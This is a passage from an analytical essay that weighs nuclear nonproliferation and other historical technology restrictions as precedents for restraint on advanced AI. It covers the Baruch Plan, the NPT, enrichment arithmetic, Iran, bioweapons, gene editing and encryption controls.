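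Whatever their original aims, the two countries found a good way to reassure each other. In 1985 their new civilian presidents set up a joint committee on nuclear policy. From 1987 the presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, which had been closed to outsiders. In 1990 both governments renounced nuclear tests and promised mutual inspections, and the following year they created a joint agency to carry them out. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities, alongside the IAEA. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that rivals can abstain together, but restraint may have been easy because neither country had much to gain from a bomb.

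Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from making a weapon. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later, after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the programme. American and British teams flew out the most sensitive equipment, and the IAEA checked what remained. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

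### Why states held back

For a long time, the main explanation was that a state built the bomb if and only if it faced a military threat it could not meet any other way. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) recounts how the political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this in 1996 by proposing other explanations. The reversals usually had several causes, so it helps to look for cases in which one cause changed while the others stayed much the same.

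Taiwan is the clearest test of alliance protection. It started a weapons programme in about 1967, after China had acquired the bomb, and gave it up in the late 1970s under American pressure. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States at the time, but the United States then ended the treaty and opened full relations with China. Taiwan briefly revived its programme in 1987, and the United States again pressed it to stop. The threat from China was much the same both times, but Monteiro and Debs describe how American assurances had become less reliable by the second. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection.

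But a protector was neither sufficient nor necessary for restraint. Britain and France built their own weapons as allies of the United States. Switzerland studied the nuclear option until 1969 and then gave it up, although Monteiro and Debs find no sign that any nuclear power had prepared to defend the country. A protector can also threaten to withdraw protection from an ally that disobeys, which makes it difficult to separate reassurance from pressure in Taiwan or South Korea.

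Outside pressure can also be violent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. In a statistical study, Robison and two colleagues find that a state's risk of attack grows as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon, then drops sharply once it has one. This pattern may deter governments from starting a programme, but it also gives those that have started a reason to hide their work or finish quickly. Robichaud thinks sanctions have a mixed record against governments already determined to build a weapon, but have done more to deter others.

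Cost matters most to states that are already hesitating about building nuclear weapons. Sweden's generals could have bought a lot of conventional equipment for the price of a nuclear force. But Pakistan and North Korea are much poorer than Sweden and built bombs anyway. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started Pakistan's programme, said Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if they had to.

The effect of norms is the hardest to measure. The NPT has 191 parties, and Knox and Squassoni (2021) say most observers credit it with the pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. But a state that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses little by signing, so many members might not have sought the bomb even without the treaty. By Jo and Gartzke's count, nine of the 21 states started their first programme after 1970, when the treaty took effect, and several of those had already joined it. Those dates do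 not support the claim in *Nuclear Weapons Programs Worldwide*, a set of notes on the subject, that 1970 was a watershed after which very few new programmes began.

The same dates suggest a different effect.

| First programme began | States | Later acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|
| By 1970 | 12 | 7 |
| After 1970 | 9 | 3 |

Later nuclear weapons programmes succeeded less often. With so few cases, this could be chance, and other things changed besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supplier countries restricted exports of sensitive equipment after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, which marked a boundary but would not have stopped anyone. He says it became much more effective over three decades, as governments added export controls, stronger inspections and the threat of punishment.

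Domestic politics often decided when a programme ended. Romania's stopped after its dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, fell in 1989, and Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear sites to each other only after civilians had replaced military rulers. A new leader can drop a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake. But politics can also restart a programme. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi cancelled a nuclear explosives project in 1966 and authorised another in 1972.

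### Abstainers and first builders

The hopeful reading of this record, that states can hold back from building nuclear weapons, is largely right about the states that came later. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly. Nearly all of them have left that ability unused for decades, though most could have afforded a bomb. Some governments will thus forgo a valuable weapon even when they are able to build it.

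The nuclear record is much less encouraging about the strongest states. All the major powers of the Second World War started nuclear weapons programmes. Germany cut its effort back because it expected the bomb to arrive too late for the war, not because it thought nobody should have one. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built nuclear weapons as soon as they could or soon afterwards, and none has given them up. It is hard to find a major power that had no nuclear-armed protector and still chose not to build them.

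Many of the states that abstained also relied on American protection. Japan, Germany, South Korea and Australia rely on the American nuclear arsenal, and Sweden privately counted on American help long before it joined NATO in 2024. If the United States had not had the bomb, some of them might have built their own. Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa are better examples of restraint without a nuclear protector, but none of them was in an arms race with a superpower when it ended its programme.

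Limiting the number of nuclear states also did little to limit the number of weapons. Most countries had agreed not to build them, but Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended.

Aguirre's plan would require more restraint than countries have so far shown with nuclear weapons. He wants the United States and China each to decide against superintelligence before either has it, so neither could rely on another country's superintelligence for protection. The closest precedents are Argentina and Brazil, which opened their nuclear sites to each other before either had a bomb, though they had far less reason to compete than the United States and China do.

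## Whether peaceful nuclear technology could be kept apart from the bomb

Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons but kept their nuclear power stations. Campaigners for narrow AI similarly want people to keep the useful part of a technology and give up the dangerous part. Governments have been trying to do this with nuclear energy since 1946, which makes it the closest historical test of the idea.

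### Sorting safe work from dangerous work

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it. The report rejected the obvious plan, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

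The consultants' main objection to inspection was that peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, plants and reactors for most of the process. An inspector could watch a factory enrich uranium without learning what its owners meant to do with it. Inspection would also require many people, about 300 for a single large enrichment plant. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognise a factory that worked on a new principle.

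The consultants proposed to divide nuclear work by what it made physically possible, so that nobody would have to judge intentions.

| Open to countries and companies | Reserved for an international authority |
|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Mining and refining uranium |
| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Enriching uranium |
| Power reactors with "denatured" fuel, under some supervision | Making and separating plutonium |
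| | Research on atomic explosives |

A new body under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run everything in the right-hand column. This would make inspection much easier, because only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a warning sign, whatever the owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own soil.

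Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that safe nuclear activities could not exist without dangerous ones. The fuel for safe power reactors had to come from dangerous plants, and they estimated that each kilowatt of safe power would require about a kilowatt from a dangerous reactor. About half of all atomic power would therefore come from dangerous reactors, which would stay in international hands. Narrow AI tools made from a general model depend on that model in much the same way.

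The consultants also wrote that the line "will not stay fixed" as technology changes, and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence.

### What became of denatured fuel

Denaturing was meant to spoil bomb material as an explosive but leave it usable as fuel, by mixing it with another isotope of the same element. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process could separate the two again. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel of a safe power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs.

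In an April press release from the US Department of State (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected newspaper readers' impression that denaturing nuclear fuel by adding an isotope made it harmless. They thought a country would need one to three years to build and use a plant that removed the isotope, but a country that already had one might begin significant bomb production within months. They also said that in some cases denaturing would only make a bomb much weaker.

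A 1962 nuclear test showed that the label "reactor-grade" does not guarantee that plutonium is unusable in a bomb. Plutonium in used power-station fuel contains a good deal of plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up while fuel stays in a reactor and was supposed to spoil the plutonium for weapons. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium anyway. The US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the test successful and gives a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Jones (2013), in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, notes that the government released few other facts and that people still argue about the details, so some doubt remains about how impure plutonium can be and still explode well.

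Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that denaturing is not technically possible, which seems too strong for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The strength of the barrier therefore depends on how much enrichment is left to do.

### How the Baruch Plan changed the proposal

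President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's ideas. His speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working.

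The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the Americans. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium and about its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted both before deciding whether to continue.

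Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country's own law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, won Stalin's approval for a proposal that included permanent international inspection. But Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already under way, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that the proposal does not mean either man wanted an agreement.

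The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947.

Baruch's fight over the veto was probably a distraction. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, by war if necessary, whatever the voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections were a more serious obstacle, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have opened the Soviet Union to people it regarded as potential enemies. Many American officials also expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it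 up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and there is no evidence in the record that a better negotiator would have saved it.

The governments never tested whether safe nuclear work could be kept separate from dangerous work. Their failure is better evidence about timing than about whether the separation was possible, because one side already had the weapon and the other was hurrying to get it.

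### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a scheme called Atoms for Peace to the United Nations. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector and adviser. Most of the help went directly from one government to another, with the United States and other suppliers providing reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise of peaceful use.

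This left nuclear work in national hands, with promises and inspections meant to keep it peaceful, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had thought hopeless. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, cites a historical judgement that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced many of the main parts of today's control system. Both effects arose because suppliers gave countries useful skills and could demand inspections in exchange.

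Suppliers of peaceful nuclear technology did not always demand inspections. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured the right to inspect. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium.

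India called the device a peaceful nuclear explosive and said it had kept its promise. The argument was less strange then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging and extracting gas. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and a promise of peaceful use left open whether India could build one.

The consultants' 1946 list of dangerous activities included both plutonium-producing reactors and separation plants. Canada and the United States had helped India with work on that list, relying on India's word that its purpose was peaceful. India's test therefore does not show that the consultants drew the line between safe and dangerous activities in the wrong place.

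### The treaty's bargain and its inspectors

By 1974 the NPT had been in force for four years, though India had not joined. Members without the bomb agree to forgo it and accept safeguards. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

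The treaty restricts states much later in the process than the 1946 plan did. It forbids making a weapon, but a member may mine and enrich uranium or separate plutonium if it declares the material and uses it peacefully. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, says that a state can keep to its obligations while coming within "a screw's turn" of a bomb. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

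Safeguards are meant to detect missing nuclear material early enough for other countries to act. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The goal is to detect a loss within about a month for material that could go almost straight into a weapon, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

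Accounting for nuclear material works well at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras and other checks as well as the accounts.

The original safeguards also covered only what a government declared. That let Iraq pursue a secret programme while it was a member of the treaty, and Romania and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium. In response, the Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access. Robichaud counted 140 states that had accepted it, but the IAEA cannot impose it on the others.

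### How much of the work reactor fuel requires

The most awkward thing the treaty permits is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Common reactor fuel contains about 4%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. An enrichment plant splits its starting material, called feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers with less, called tails. Engineers measure the work this takes in separative work units (SWU), which are expressed in kilograms but don't measure an amount of uranium.

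To calculate the effort, they assign each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how well separated they are. The work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed.

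Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and the same amount of uranium-235 must come out as goes in, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.25 kg, of natural uranium.

| | Amount (kg) | V | Amount × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 90% | 1 | 1.758 | 1.8 |
| Tails, 0.3% | 217.25 | 5.771 | 1,253.8 |
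| Feed, 0.711% | 218.25 | 4.869 | 1,062.6 |

The work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

Suppose the plant first makes 4% uranium, then enriches it to 90% in a second step. If the second step's leftovers are as rich as natural uranium, so that the plant can reuse them as feed, the second step needs about 27.1 kg of 4% uranium. Each kilogram takes 5.28 SWU to make, for a total of 143 SWU. Nearly three quarters of the work is therefore done by the time the uranium reaches the level of reactor fuel. The same calculation works for other stopping points.

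| Level reached | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 27.1 kg | 143 SWU | 74% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 SWU | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The shares depend somewhat on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. If the second step also stripped its tails to 0.3%, reaching 4% would take 128 SWU, or two thirds of the total. In either case, most of the work comes early because the plant removes most of the unwanted atoms then. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and 4% fuel has only 24.

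Limiting enrichment to 4% is still useful, since uranium at that level cannot explode. But a country with a plant that makes it has most of what it needs for a bomb. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 separative work units (SWU) to enrich. By the IAEA's measure, a bomb needs about 28 kg of 90% uranium, which takes 5,400 SWU. A plant that could fuel one reactor could therefore produce material for about 20 bombs a year from natural uranium. Starting with a stock of 4% fuel, it could produce that material nearly four times as fast, ignoring the time needed to rearrange the machines.

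A rule that limits only how highly uranium is enriched would let a country legally do most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. To give other countries much warning, the rule must also limit how much enriched uranium a country stores and how many enrichment machines it runs. Advocates of limits on AI training compute face a related choice about where to set a threshold.

### Iran

Iran has tested the separation between peaceful nuclear technology and the bomb more than any other country. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the start and says its programme is peaceful. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003.

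The agreement that Iran signed with six powers in 2015 capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at about 200 kg of uranium, and required Iran to put thousands of centrifuges into storage. A bomb would take roughly 840 kg of uranium enriched to that level, so Iran could keep about a quarter of what it would need for one. American officials estimated that together these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

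The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. In 2021 Iran started to enrich uranium to 60%, a level ordinary power stations do not use. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg at that level by 13 June 2025. Enriching this to 90% would yield about 290 kg, enough for about ten bombs, and 98% of the enrichment work was already done. The NPT sets no maximum for enrichment, and the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June because Iran had failed to account for undeclared material and activities.

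Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. The bombs damaged the enrichment machines, but the attacks also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA in July. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check Iran's uranium stockpile since the attacks.

Iran's case supports the narrow claim that limits on peaceful nuclear work can keep a country well short of a bomb. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until after the United States withdrew from the agreement. The case also shows that the treaty's own line between peaceful and military work gives little protection if such an agreement collapses. Robichaud wrote before the 2025 attacks that a more patient Iran might already have succeeded.

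### Whether civil programmes lead to bombs

Iran and India are striking cases, but they don't show how often civil nuclear technology leads to weapons. Two political scientists who have studied the wider record appear to disagree.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised to supply another with nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. He compared countries statistically, allowing for differences such as industrial capacity and military disputes. Those that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, particularly if they also faced military threats. He argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, which tempts leaders who feel insecure.

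Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) also compares countries year by year, but looks at whether they had power reactors in operation or under construction, and adds case studies. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller agrees that such programmes improve a country's technical ability. But they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to discover, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions. Taiwan fits this argument because it needed American fuel for its power stations when Washington pressed it to stop its weapons work.

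A simple reading of the record also supports Miller on power stations. About 30 countries run them, and more than 20 of those have no nuclear weapons. Of the ten states that have built a bomb, only India and Pakistan had a commercial power station running first, and neither used material from it in its first bomb. Israel and North Korea have never had a commercial power station.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two men counted different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors such as CIRUS, training and help with making fuel, all of which a country can receive without building a power station. Help can also increase the risk of a weapons programme but leave it small. If it tripled the yearly chance of starting one from 0.1% to 0.3%, about nine in ten recipients would still not have done so after 40 years.

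The two findings still conflict in part, because many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied concerned power reactors, which Miller's results suggest add little danger. Fuhrmann's method also has trouble separating cause from effect, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help. He tried to correct for this, but governments hide such intentions, so no statistical correction can be fully convincing. Miller's conclusion depends on other countries being willing to watch and punish, and a power programme would offer much less protection if suppliers stopped caring what their customers did.

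Together, the two studies suggest that the type of help matters more than whether a country has nuclear energy. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) supports this with the finding that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, plutonium separation or bomb design. Those are largely the activities that the 1946 consultants wanted to keep out of national hands.

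A few countries have voluntarily accepted a similar limit. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium, and it has since built four large power reactors. It buys their fuel abroad, so its restraint depends on other countries continuing to enrich uranium.

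## Other restricted technologies, and how far history applies to AI

Nuclear weapons are an unusual precedent because after Hiroshima everyone could see what they did. Advocates of restraint on AI also cite technologies that frightened people less, or that companies wanted more than armies did.

### How often people decline a technology

Grace (2022) makes the broadest claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people assume. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Sometimes a technology is delayed even though nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a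 serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These examples show that a very useful technology can go undeveloped for decades. They are weaker evidence about technologies that make their developers rich. Most people who die of strep A live in poor countries, so a company could expect little revenue from a vaccine, whereas customers already pay for each new AI model. Grace also describes her judgements about which technologies have substantial economic value as guesses.

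Grace also compares very dangerous AI to machines with no value, which nobody feels pressure to build. If superintelligence would probably destroy the world, its builder would lose along with everyone else. But this discourages builders only if they believe it, and Grace acknowledges that they may be wrong about the danger or may care more about scientific success than about later harm.

In a survey for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas sorts a long list of delayed and abandoned technologies by cause. Some delays were not deliberate. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before someone invented the flying shuttle, which carries thread across a loom, in 1733. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Local tastes, quarrels between officials or earlier investments in something else held back other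 technologies. Maas finds only a few cases in which people seem to have refrained out of real concern about risks, treaties, their country's standing or public opinion.

Those few cases matter most to campaigners, who want people to hold back from AGI on purpose. Maas thinks the other cases are useful too, because they show that a technology can stall for many reasons besides being impossible, and that governments could influence some of those reasons. That is fair, but a mistaken rumour about sawmills provides little evidence about whether rival states can keep a deliberate promise.

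### Biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, destroy its stocks and continue only defensive research. Three months later, he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

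The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that American planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb", which hostile countries could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. The review also notes that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale.

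Nixon was therefore giving up a weapon that worked, which makes this one of the better examples of restraint. But the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so it lost little of its ability to deter an attack. It also stood to gain if poorer countries followed its example.

In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its programme at the time. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons work. The Federation's *Biopreparat* describes about forty research and production sites, where roughly half the staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures.

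Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme, interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists. In testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), he counted 40 to 50 facilities run by Biopreparat and three ministries, as well as a large military test site. He also concluded that American disinformation had not provoked the Soviet Union into breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

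The convention had no inspectors to catch any of this. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose commercial secrets.

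The United States has kept to its renunciation for more than half a century, even though its main rival cheated. It could tolerate this because it had other ways to deter an attack. A government that expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage could not be so relaxed about a rival's secret programme.

### Recombinant DNA, cloning and gene editing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer in people. According to Vermeer's RAND comparison of four technologies, leading scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and a committee of scientists asked the rest of the world to do the same. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere complied.

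In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research should resume with precautions that depended on the danger of each experiment. The general pause had lasted less than a year. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause, but it doesn't show that scientists will give up a technology. Vermeer thinks the pause worked because few people were involved, they shared the same values, and they kept to technical questions about safety. The AI industry had much less such agreement in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Vermeer notes that developers, including many who had signed the letter, ignored it at once.

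Vermeer also classifies recombinant DNA as having no military use, because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. That leaves out the hardest part of the comparison with AI. When the Soviet scientists joined the agreement at Asilomar, their government was already building a secret weapons industry that would use the new genetics.

Human cloning is a stronger example of a technology being given up. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries passed their own bans without needing a treaty. Governments failed to agree on one because some also wanted to ban cloning for medical research, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

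Grace considers human cloning valuable because it could make a country more competitive. If so, the lack of human cloning is a remarkable case of rivals holding back without an agreement. But few governments or companies have had a strong reason to try it. A scientist's clone would take more than twenty years to grow up and might choose another career, the procedure often fails in animals, and most people find the idea repugnant.

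Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, has more obvious uses. By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a fairly cheap and precise method of editing DNA, and in 2015 some of them called for a pause on using it to create babies. Despite this call, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had used it on embryos that became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

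Vermeer rightly calls this a failure of governance, but the aftermath is more encouraging. China punished a scientist who might have given it a lead, and no clinic has openly offered the procedure since. Doctors can use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease by editing patients' blood-forming cells, and their children don't inherit the changes. So far, medicine has kept the useful application and mostly avoided the forbidden one, but that may not last. In 2019, leading scientists disagreed about a second call for a pause, and in 2025 an American start-up raised money to study embryo editing.

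### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The idea appeared in both American science fiction and a secret government report in May 1941. Three countries later tested such weapons repeatedly and decided not to deploy them, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020).

The historians interviewed by Kaplan, in *Death Dust*, mainly blame technical difficulties and low military value for the end of the American and Soviet programmes, although Maas includes the case in his survey and it sounds like an impressive act of restraint. The Americans had chosen tantalum-182 as their radioactive material. It has a half-life of about 114 days, so a stockpile would lose almost nine tenths of its strength in a year and the army would have to keep replacing it. The reactors that could make more were being used to make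 plutonium for bombs, which were far more destructive. The United States also knew too little about the Soviet programme to feel threatened by it. The Soviet programme faded after its senior supporters were no longer involved, which was the case by 1958.

The two governments later tried to negotiate a treaty against radiological weapons and failed. The UN General Assembly adopted *Radiological weapons* (2023) by 164 votes to four, with 13 abstentions. The resolution called on all states not to make such weapons and urged talks on a binding ban on their use. The programmes had ended decades earlier, so diplomacy cannot explain why they ended. Armies dropped these weapons mostly because they worked poorly and a better one was available.

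### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anybody outside governments had a use for it. Then, just as businesses were starting to connect their computers, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer describes how the agency tried and failed to stop the government from funding the research, then used arms export rules against researchers and provoked hearings in Congress. In 1979 it began consulting academics openly, and for a time they accepted a limited security review of their work.

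The agreement broke down as the internet grew. For most of the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only weak versions, commonly with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion keys a second can find the right one in about 18 minutes at most. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. The limit on key length was a numerical cap on the strength of a widely useful technology, much like the caps on training compute that some campaigners propose.

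The cap didn't last. Banks, shops and hospitals needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing customers to foreign ones. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, legally exported its code as a printed book, and people abroad scanned it into computers. American courts also began to treat code as a form of speech. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that wide use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government lifted most of the controls within a few years.

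Vermeer thinks the rules probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption but did not keep it from the determined users who most worried the NSA. The rules also did lasting damage because software makers had built in the weak "export-grade" option. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick some websites and browsers into using it.

Of these technologies, encryption is the most like AI, because it is software that businesses everywhere wanted. But a student could run strong encryption on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes a vast number of specialised chips. The history of encryption is therefore a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall an open-weight model, but not to whether it could prevent the next large training run.

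The American government also never proposed to give up encryption. It wanted to keep the best versions for itself and deny them to others, which gave companies and foreign governments good reason to resist.

### Whether a society has given up a general-purpose technology

When people have held back for a long time, they have given up a single application and kept the wider technology. Biologists still grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines, and hospitals still use radioactive materials. Giving up general-purpose AI might be more like giving up electricity, which people use for nearly everything.

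Historians now largely reject the most famous supposed example of a society giving up a widely useful technology, Tokugawa Japan's 250-year ban on firearms. Noel Perrin popularised the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and Maas includes it in his survey. The shogun's government restricted who could make and own guns but never abolished them, and regional lords kept them in their armouries. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how farmers used large numbers of guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Japanese soldiers fired few shots mainly because the country was at peace. Even if Japan had given up guns, it would not have given up a general-purpose technology.

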